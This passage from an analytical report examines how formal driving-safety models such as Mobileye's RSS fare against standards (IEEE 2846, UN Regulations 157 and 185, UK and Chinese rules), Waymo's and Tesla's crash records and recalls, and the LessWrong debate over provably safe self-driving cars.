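The engineering body IEEE began with a similar plan. Weast chaired its working group, which was originally called "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". Semiconductor Digest reported that the standard would use RSS as its starting point, be mathematically verifiable, and include a method and tools for testing whether a car conformed.

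IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, is much more modest. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. An overview by IEEE (2022) covers seven driving scenarios, including following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction with a blocked view. For each, the standard specifies which properties of other road users' movement need an upper or lower bound.

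Under IEEE 2846, when the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. If another vehicle is behind the car, the developer must also assume a maximum acceleration and response time for it, and a minimum braking rate. In RSS, these quantities are b_max, a_accel, ρ and b_min. The standard therefore kept the inputs to the RSS distance formula but not the formula, and it gives no values for the inputs.

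Because the values are missing, two developers can both consider the required assumption about how hard the car in front may brake and still get very different RSS distances. At 30 m/s, with the illustrative values for everything else, assuming maximum braking of 5 m/s² gives a distance of 69 metres, while assuming 10 m/s² gives 114 metres.

More of RSS appears in the part of the standard that is only informative. This part lists features that safety models tend to share, such as defining hazardous situations and proper responses, and distinguishing whoever started a conflict from whoever has to respond. The standard suggests seven ways to check that a model uses the assumptions, including formal proof, simulation and road testing, but sets no pass or fail criteria. According to IEEE's page for the working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not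 guarantee that a car is safe.

The working group had good reason not to fix values. It reviewed 30 documents on how road users move, in which pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. The maximum is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car that assumed pedestrians could emerge at that speed from behind every parked van would hardly move. According to IEEE (2024), a later document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and validate values for a particular setting but leaves the choice to the developer.

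By June 2022, Weast had stepped down and Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair (IEEE, 2022). Competitors writing a standard together are unlikely to make one company's formula compulsory.

### UN Regulation 157: a model driver with numbers

UN Regulation 157 shows that regulators are willing to set numerical requirements in law for a narrow driving task. It dates from 2020 and covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. The system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, so regulators need a way to determine which crashes such a driver could avoid.

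Its first performance model describes such a driver. When another car cuts in, the driver notices once that car has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing a steady 40 km/h cuts in.

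| Phase | Duration | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 s | 6.4 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is more than 10 metres when the model driver notices the cut-in, the driver avoids the crash, and the automated car has to avoid it too. If the gap is 8 metres, the crash counts as unavoidable.

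RSS with the illustrative values gives a safe distance of about 54 metres for the same two speeds, because it allows for the other car suddenly braking hard. The UN model identifies the crashes that a car must prevent, whatever software it uses, while RSS sets the gap that the car should keep and determines who is responsible if that gap closes. The original regulation also set a following gap of 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres at 60 km/h, compared with the 44 metres that RSS would require.

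A 2022 amendment raised the regulation's maximum speed to 130 km/h and added the fuzzy safety model as a second performance model. Neither model closely matched a good driver in the test on recorded near-crashes. The regulation also counts any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. According to IEEE's overview, this threshold and a German rule that lets a car assume the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s² were the only such assumptions in regulation in early 2022.

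### The 2026 UN rules and the safety case

Writing a model driver for every road and manoeuvre would be much harder than writing one for motorway lanes. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted general rules for automated driving systems, which mostly take another approach. The forum set out the rules in two legal instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, because some countries approve new vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own.

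According to Connected Automated Driving's summary, the central requirement is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is stricter than matching the average human accident rate, and it is close to the pair of requirements Mobileye proposed in 2024.

The manufacturer must show that a system meets the requirement by making a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car does not run into braking vehicles, support this with simulations, track tests and road trials, and explain why the simulator is realistic enough to trust. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, put a data recorder in the car, and continue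 monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules are also technology neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so a wholly learned system can qualify.

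The developer of a single end-to-end network may have more trouble producing the safety evidence, because they can't point to the code that keeps the car away from the vehicle in front, as the developer of a hand-written planner can. They can only show how the network behaves, and that can change with every retraining.

A formal model can still be part of the argument. One proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain their own way of applying the competent-driver standard. They could compare the car with a reference driver or argue from the car's behaviour, and the proposal would not presume any approach to be better. A manufacturer arguing from behaviour could use RSS, claiming that a car that keeps RSS distances and makes the proper responses drives at least as carefully as a competent human. Another could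 ignore RSS and use crash statistics from a suitable group of drivers.

Much of the material for a safety case comes from work under ISO 21448, the international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun or a driver who predictably treats a Level 2 system as driverless. Engineers look for conditions that could cause such hazards, then assess and reduce the risk, but the standard does not prescribe how a car must drive. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the safety authority TÜV SÜD confirmed that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complied with the standard. The certificate is evidence of careful engineering, but it does not establish how often the brakes will fail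 to act.

### National rules

Because fully automated vehicle systems are so complex, the European Union's regulation on them had already supplemented performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public about the draft UN regulation, which the American delegate praised. But a global technical regulation does not bind American carmakers until NHTSA writes it into US rules. Federal vehicle standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own cars against them. A wholly learned driver makes it no harder for a car to meet those standards. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes, but these reports provide evidence only once the cars are on the road.

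The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To be authorized, a vehicle must drive to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The second test is probabilistic, so it suits a learned system better than a requirement to prove that the system never breaks a rule. The Act does not require a particular behaviour model.

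China has gone furthest in turning the UN approach into detailed national rules. GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks. Assessors review the company's ability to manage safety, they audit its safety file, and an independent organization tests the car in simulation, on a track and on the road. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver and must meet specific requirements for different scenarios. Summaries of the standard do not mention RSS or any other compulsory behaviour model.

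China is preparing a separate test of whether automated cars obey traffic rules. A draft revision of its road traffic law would make passing such a test a condition of approval. In November 2026, a standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end systems. The guidance would not be mandatory, but it shows that Chinese officials expect applications for approval of learned systems and want to adapt the testing to those systems.

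Some Chinese local rules use distance driven as evidence of safety. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Pingshan district of Shenzhen generally requires 15,000 km of local road testing before a company may first operate with nobody in the driver's seat. Up to five matching vehicles can share the distance. At 30 km/h, that is 500 hours, or 1 per cent of the 50,000 hours that people are said to drive between accidents. This much testing can expose a bad system, but it is too little to show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

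| Rules | Formal behaviour model | Safety case | Tests | Statistics from the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Not required in the car; model drivers set the standard | Safety documents and an audit | Yes, some with numerical limits | Reports after approval |
| UN rules of 2026 | Optional, as part of the argument | Yes, the main evidence | Simulation, track and road | Monitoring after release |
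| US federal rules | No | Not part of the traditional standards | Equipment, certified by the manufacturer | Crash reports |
| UK Act of 2024 | No | Left to detailed rules | Left to detailed rules | Government monitoring |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | None in published summaries | Yes, audited | Independent simulation, track and road tests | Minimum distances in some local trials |

### RSS as an outside test

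A specification can be useful even if no car runs it as code. IEEE 2846 explicitly counts "off-board" checkers as safety models, and Weast proposed RSS to regulators as a measure of how a car performs. A tester could drive ahead of a car controlled by a single network, brake at 8 m/s², and record whether the car behind had kept a safe distance and how soon and how hard it braked. This test would not require knowing how the network works internally. UN Regulation 157 already takes a similar approach to cut-ins.

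An outside test can catch perception errors that an RSS guard inside the car could miss. On a test track, the tester measures every position independently of the car, so a car that overlooks a lorry fails.

Testing a learned car against RSS does not prove that it will always follow the rule. If the car passes 10,000 staged tests without breaking the rule, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would break the rule in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar cases, and they learn much less about dissimilar ones. Developers could also train the network on the published scenarios, and the drop in performance on unfamiliar hazards in Fail2Drive suggests that good results on those scenarios would not carry over fully to new ones. RSS used as a test defines failure precisely, but the evidence that failures are rare is again statistical, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

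The more practical objection is that regulators could have adopted RSS as a test at any time since 2017 but have mostly asked for other evidence. One likely reason is that someone would have to set the parameters. Weast's own slides show a Porsche 911 GT3 braking at 12.57 m/s² and a 1996 Honda Civic at 8.19 m/s². With the other illustrative values, the RSS distance at 30 m/s is 123 metres behind a car that brakes like the Porsche and 104 metres behind one that brakes like the Civic. Requiring the longer distance would slow traffic to allow for a few sports cars, but a regulator who required the shorter one would be accepting that an automated car may hit a Porsche from behind.

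With a safety case, regulators let the manufacturer choose values such as the assumed braking rate, then judge whether the choice was reasonable. Two companies can therefore assume quite different braking rates without the public knowing, although Mobileye wanted such trade-offs to be explicit. Regulators could fix this without adopting the RSS formula by requiring each manufacturer to publish the values it uses for the assumptions in IEEE 2846. The developer of a wholly learned system may have no such values to publish, and would have to derive them from the system's behavior on a test track.

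## Road records and commercial results

The new UN rules require companies to monitor their cars after release, but almost all the public evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to its safety page. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates.

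### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes that other people caused. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the 95 per cent intervals reflect random variation in Waymo's own crashes.

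| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The human figures come from police records and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, and Waymo applies it on its safety page to almost five times that distance.

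The benchmark also includes old cars, which have fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

For an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 per cent of the 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers' (interval 60 to 75 per cent). The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.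 In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on just two crashes.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

The two studies give very different estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to dense streets and added unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is the better match for its taxis, which work mostly on dense streets, but it makes the result depend more on a statistical model. The direction of the difference between Waymo's taxis and human drivers is therefore much more certain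 than its size.

The usual figure of 50,000 hours between human accidents also needs adjusting before it is compared with a fleet's record. It comes from dividing total mileage by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. On average, a vehicle was in a crash once every 304,000 miles, or about every 30,000 hours at the same average speed of 10 mph.

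RSS concerns responsibility, which none of these totals measure. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to 5 of its 64 crashes and may have been in 5 more. That is one such crash every 5 to 10 million miles, or every 250,000 to 500,000 hours at 20 mph. If these crashes count as failures, Waymo's failure rate was 20 to 40 times Mobileye's target of one per 10 million hours.

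Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping RSS distances should produce this pattern, but so should attentive driving with quick reactions.

### Deaths and new software

The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo drove. If the police records are complete, Waymo had at most three, because only three of its crashes caused serious injury or death. A fleet only as safe as the human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

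Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. It instead cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. The evidence is useful but depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces both drivers.

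Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. A new version may drive differently, and it would need its own record to show with 95 per cent confidence that it beats the human rate:

| What the new version has to show | Miles needed without such a crash |
|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 0.8 million |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes | 14 million |
| Fewer fatal crashes | 136 million |
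| The 2017 RSS paper's target of one death per billion hours, at 30 mph | 90 billion |

A large fleet can reach the first two distances fairly quickly. The third takes so long that the company will probably have changed the software again before the fleet finishes. The last is more than 300 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

### Recalls and investigations

Crash statistics leave out mistakes that hurt nobody, and Waymo has had several. In December 2025, it recalled 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software, but most of the violations under review came after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).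 NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is examining incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026.

In April 2026, Waymo decided to issue a recall because its cars could drive into floodwater on faster roads. While working on a permanent fix, the company changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep the cars away from places where this was more likely, according to NHTSA. It later paused service in Atlanta after one of its cars stopped in floodwater, the Miami Herald reported.

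Road works on freeways have been a more persistent problem. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones six times around Phoenix in April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco area on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars could fail to recognize the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

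The problem continued after that recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police who were slowing the traffic behind them. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard", and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall covered all 4,488 cars, and the company had no fix ready. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

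A separate Waymo recall in November concerned police hand signals at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then briefly had its view of the officer blocked. Claims Journal reports that Waymo had already finished updating the cars.

A rule about following distance would have prevented few of these mistakes, because a car can drive in a closed lane and still be a safe distance from everyone. The repeated incidents also weaken Mobileye's argument about controllability, at least as applied to Waymo. Waymo's system represents objects explicitly and has detailed maps and a separate validation layer, but neither the school-bus problem nor the construction-zone problem was easy to fix.

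NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating one collision of a kind that RSS does cover. According to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The RSS paper's parked-car example is almost identical. Whether the Waymo complied with RSS would depend on its speed and on the maximum running speed that regulators let it assume for a hidden child.

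### Tesla and companies without published mileage

Drivers have covered more than 14 billion miles with Tesla's supervised system, about 50 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars have traveled. The safety record over those miles reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver. In June 2026, the owners' website showed one critical intervention every 1,950 miles. If the software made a dangerous mistake that often and drivers corrected all but one in 1,000, the cars would crash once every 1.95 million miles, compared with one injury crash every 1.5 million for Waymo. Without a driver, the same software would make an uncorrected dangerous mistake every 1,950 miles.

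In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. The driver was supposed to prevent both, so these reports are also evidence about how well people supervise the system.

Tesla's taxi service is a better comparison with Waymo. It started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat, and it now also runs cars without a monitor inside. Any safety record should separate the two, because a monitor can prevent a crash that would otherwise count against the software.

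Tesla has to report its taxi crashes to NHTSA, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage. Comparing Tesla's crash count with Waymo's would also be misleading, because NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in the month Tesla's service began. Waymo's earlier reports include many small bumps that no company would have to report now. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

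Tesla's service was also still much smaller than Waymo's. In May 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in 10 cities, and the Miami Herald reported that neither Tesla nor Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, matched its scale. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo is the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

Wayve's agreements with carmakers are evidence of demand for its software, but they do not show its crash rate. A fair comparison with Wayve or the Chinese robotaxi services would need their driverless mileage and their crashes, counted the same way as local human drivers' crashes.

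### Mobileye's position

Mobileye earns most of its money from driver assistance and has not yet built a driverless record of its own. As of late October, it had not started driverless operation with its partner MOIA, which was planned for 2026.

In June, Mobileye announced its own robotaxi service in an American city, starting in 2027 with about 100 cars and growing to around 17,000 within five years, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye announces plans for a vertically integrated Robotaxi service* (2026). The technology writer 章 (2026), in *Mobileye创始人，去造机器人了*, reports Shashua's reasons: suitable vehicles are easier to get, the sensors and computers are more mature, and the company has clearer data about demand. He expects each car to bring in about $125,000 a year and cost less than $100,000. At full size, the fleet would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, roughly as much as the whole company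 does now.

If the first 100 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 5 million miles annually. At the human rates in Waymo's comparison, people driving that distance would have about 19 injury crashes, only one of them serious. A good first year could therefore show that the cars have fewer injury crashes than people do, but it would be too little driving to draw conclusions about serious ones.

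On 23 July, Shashua said he would step down as Mobileye's chief executive once the board found a successor. He said it was the right time to set up leadership for the company's next stage, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026). He will stay on the board and reportedly plans to focus on longer-term work such as humanoid robots. In January, Mobileye had agreed to buy Mentee, a robotics company he co-founded, for about $900 million.

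By then, Mobileye was worth $7.4 billion, down from $17 billion when it returned to the stock market in 2022. Its shares fell almost 15 per cent after its July results. 章 gives three reasons, none of which has much to do with RSS: a large part of the profit came from a government research incentive, the company forecast lower revenue for the next quarter, and nobody knew who would replace Shashua.

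Mobileye's sales to existing customers were healthier than one would expect from its share price. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew by 13 per cent while its ten largest customers built 3 per cent fewer cars. Mobileye and Tesla, its best-known former customer, split in 2016, a year before RSS appeared. They gave conflicting accounts of the split, which involved Tesla's plans for its own vision software and Mobileye's concerns about how Tesla used its product.

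### Does commercial success refute formal models?

Tesla's customers have used a learned driving system for billions of miles, which shows that a company can sell a useful system without writing out the rules of driving. But the system relies on drivers to catch its mistakes, so its sales do not show that the software is safe without them.

Mobileye's falling market value is even weaker evidence against RSS. It also reflects investors' views of the company's chips, competition, robots and change of leadership, and most cars with Mobileye technology use it for driver assistance. A carmaker that chose a rival might have wanted a smoother planner, a lower price or more control over its software. We could learn about formal models from that choice only if we knew that the carmaker had considered the safety check itself and rejected it.

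A learned system could also succeed commercially with a formal check inside it, as Nvidia's design may. Real evidence against formal models would come from a driverless service that matches Waymo's record over a similar distance without a separate safety specification. Tesla's taxis could eventually provide that evidence if they have no such specification and Tesla publishes its mileage.

### Does Waymo's record vindicate engineered systems?

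Waymo's record is strong evidence that Waymo's whole service is safer than human driving where it operates. It is much weaker evidence about which part of the service deserves the credit. Waymo differs from Tesla in many ways besides its safety checks:

| | Waymo's taxis | Tesla's supervised cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who can help | Remote staff, who supply information | A driver, who can take over at once |
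| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Maps | High-definition | Ordinary road maps |
| Where they drive | Selected cities, without freeways since November 2026 | Wherever the owner takes them |
| Who looks after the cars | The company | The owner |

Any of these could lower the crash rate. Waymo considers several kinds of sensor essential. If it is right, a learned planner with no written rules might also do well with the same sensors, and Waymo's software might do badly with cameras alone.

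The choice of roads also affects crash rates. Quartz (2026) notes that critics point to Waymo's reliance on roads it has already mapped, and its main cities get little snow. Waymo's benchmark accounts for location, so easy districts do not explain the whole difference from human drivers. But Waymo can also stop using a road after a problem, as it did with freeways and flood-prone areas. This is sensible safety management, and it keeps the crash rate low even when engineers have not fixed the software. Tesla has less freedom to do this because buyers expect their cars to work on the roads they normally drive.

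Remote staff make the comparison even harder. They provide information when a car meets something unusual, so the crash rate reflects both the cars and the staff. Their effect could be small when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to ask them, and large when a car meets a confusing set of cones. Waymo says they have helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its program in line with the industry's best practices.

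Price and fleet size affect the comparison less directly, because a company's crash record partly reflects the business it chose. Costly sensors suit taxis that earn money all day, and this business favours dense cities and fleets of thousands. For millions of private cars, cheap cameras are more suitable, and the larger fleet also supplies more data.

Waymo has been replacing its hand-written software, including the planner, with learned parts while building up this record. A crash rate that stayed low during this change would support learned planners at least as much as engineered ones. Teoh and colleagues find that the overall reduction is consistent with earlier studies of Waymo and its predecessor at Google, so the change did not cause an obvious decline in safety through 2024.

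The record is therefore consistent with Mobileye's view that a car can combine learning with explicit checks, but it does not show that the checks are necessary. It supports RSS even less, because Waymo has not said that its validation layer uses the RSS formulas. Waymo could help show whether the checks are necessary by publishing how often that layer rejects a planned path and how many of the rejected paths end in a crash when the car follows them in simulation.

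## What driving shows about proving safety in an open world

Unlike crash records, which describe how a fleet has driven so far, a proof is meant to cover driving that has not happened yet. Some AI safety researchers want such proofs for AI systems in general, an idea called provably safe AI. Critics doubt that a proof can establish much about an open world, where a system meets things that nobody thought to include in the mathematics. Both sides have argued over RSS because it offers a proof about a machine that moves among people.

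### Manheim's case for a provable car

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (Manheim, 2024) aims to show that proofs can be useful in the physical world, without claiming that they make AI safe in general. It builds its safety guarantee in layers. The car's software runs on a kernel, the core of an operating system, that is proven to avoid certain faults and finish its tasks within a known maximum time. The sensors' failure rates are measured, and error detection and redundancy provide further protection. RSS then limits what the car may do, based on the sensor data.

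These layers fit together quite well. For example, RSS assumes that the car responds within the time ρ, and a proved limit on running time helps to establish that. The result would be a bound on risk rather than certainty, and Manheim accepts that any such proof is conditional. Engineers would prove that the car does not crash in a given situation if Newton's laws hold, without verifying the laws themselves.

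He also defines safety by what the car causes. People call a defensive driver safe even though someone else could still hit them, and he thinks the same standard should apply to a machine.

Neural networks are hard to verify, so Manheim suggests verifying a runtime guard instead. The guard would be simple code that blocks any rule-breaking command from the network. The network might still drive badly in other ways, but it would stay inside what he calls a "provably safe box".

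### The toy-world objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected to its original claim that if other cars obey the law, or if all cars follow RSS, those cars will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. He pointed out that cars with perfect sensors could still crash if the road was more slippery than the car estimated, if the software misread the layout of the road from correct data, or if an obstruction forced cars off the marked road for a few metres. In his view, RSS proves that accidents do not happen in an extremely simplified toy world. Whether the result carries over to real roads is the whole question for provably safe AI, so an article defending the idea has to address it.

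Manheim left the problem of slippery roads to ordinary engineering analysis and stressed that his claim was about not causing accidents. Habryka answered that neither he nor Manheim really cares about responsibility, and that if RSS's assumptions about pedestrians were wrong, it would let a car drive recklessly near them.

Manheim then conceded the wording and changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents. The edited sentence also makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts, lightning and meteors. But he thought Habryka was asking for something no system can offer. He argued that if a system counts as safe only when nobody near it is ever harmed, the only safe AI is a "universal dictator" that controls everyone else.

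Manheim pointed to the paper's rule that a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. Habryka was wrong to say that RSS ignores pedestrians, but this rule only covers people the car can see. A car can comply with RSS and still hit a child who runs out from a hidden spot, so Habryka's worry is justified in the most important case.

Even the corrected sentence is too strong, since the RSS proof also depends on the car's brakes and on rules that cover the situation.

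Another commenter questioned the idea of causing an accident. If a car skids on oil, the cause might be a saboteur who poured it or the driver of a lorry that tipped over, and if it skids on ice, the cause might be a city that failed to salt the road. RSS avoids this search for earlier causes because it is limited to road users and their proper responses. Taken literally, its rules mean the skidding car is responsible for not braking at b_min, unless regulators have set a lower value for slippery roads. This is clear, but it means a car can be responsible for a crash that a careful driver could not have avoided either.

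### Things the car has never seen

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich raised a problem with Manheim's plan that better wording cannot fix. The plan follows standard safety engineering, which combines the failure probabilities of parts such as brakes. Extending this to perception requires the system to estimate its own uncertainty and act cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers this solved for random variation among familiar scenes but not for unfamiliar ones. A network can detect that something is new only if it represents it differently from familiar things, and he believes that nobody can guarantee this. If the network's internal numbers for the roof of an overturned lorry closely resemble its numbers for open road, a later check on those numbers cannot tell the two apart.

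Prediction has the same gap, because toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented scooters can move in ways the model does not include. Dietterich concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it affects his narrower goal, a car that does not cause accidents. He compared that goal to software security, where code that is provably free of known technical flaws is worth having even though a con artist can still talk an employee into revealing a password.

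The comparison is imperfect. A con artist bypasses the verified code, but an unrecognized lorry makes one of the proof's premises false, because RSS assumes that the sensing state contains every relevant road user. A car that drives into the lorry has caused an accident by Manheim's definition as well as Habryka's.

But engineers can put an upper bound on the rate of such failures without recognizing each one. A car tested on a representative sample of roads meets unfamiliar objects as often as they occur, so enough test driving without a dangerous miss bounds the failure rate, whatever the objects were. This bound is statistical evidence rather than proof, and it holds only while the roads stay much the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them, which would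 make earlier test results unreliable.

### Can a simple guard confine a complex driver?

One commenter, who did not dispute the rest of the post, doubted the provably safe box. They expected a guard either to restrict the car so much that it could not drive well, or to allow actions that nobody had proved safe.

Manheim admitted that this is the most challenging part and that some problems remain unsolved, but saw no reason to think it impossible. The RSS rule about avoiding other people's crashes is the hardest to enforce, and the guarantee of not being at fault does not need it. Right-of-way rules are simple if the car correctly detects that they apply, and lane changes depend on a simple distance formula. Apart from these rules, the guard mostly has to limit speed.

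Manheim has the stronger argument if the guard has correct positions and speeds. RSS lets the planner take any action that keeps safe distances, and the proof covers all of those actions. But his argument assumes correct detection. A guard that relies on the network's perception can allow a dangerous action, and one that brakes for every doubtful reading will stop too often.

Experiments with guards support a mild form of both halves of the commenter's worry. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested in simulation prevented many crashes, but it made the car slower and has no proof of safety. The lidar checker built by Jackson and colleagues has a proof, but the proof covers only obstacles larger than the permitted gaps between lidar points.

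### Provable safety modulo assumptions

Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers would state every assumption and measure progress by how much they reduce those assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed the title of his post to match.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes researchers who use formal verification to check that a perception network's errors stay within certain bounds, even though they do not know how the network works. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Instead of assuming that perception is correct, the method assumes that its errors are usually no larger than a stated size. A street is harder than a carrier deck in one respect, because the drone's target is known in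 advance.

The same test shows where the assumptions behind RSS have become smaller:

| RSS assumes that | Work that shrinks the assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The software obeys the rules | Verified kernels, machine-checked proofs for a single lane | Lane changes, junctions, pedestrians |
| The car responds in time | Proved limits on running time | Slow or broken hardware |
| The road gives enough grip | Separate limits for separate conditions | Noticing ice early enough |
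| The sensing state is complete | Lidar certificates, bounds on a network's errors | Unfamiliar objects, traffic lights |
| Other drivers keep within limits | Measurements of how people brake | The few who brake harder |

Assuming less about other drivers can also make a car drive worse. If engineers assume that the car in front might brake harder, they rely less on its driver's behaviour, but their own car has to leave a longer gap. Progress should therefore mean assuming less while driving equally well.

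This approach has a practical advantage because broken assumptions are much more common than crashes. A fleet can record every time a vehicle ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit, and these events almost never hurt anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to use the rate of broken assumptions. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a safety property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that drives for 10,000 hours in its lifetime, with each hour counted as a step, an ε of one in a million means the proof holds for the car's whole life with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound falls to 37 per cent.

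Assumptions that were true at release can become false later. Dietterich recommends the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organization must maintain through monitoring and through investigating near misses. In his summary, the biggest threat is often budget cuts or staff turnover in the team that does this work.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks for

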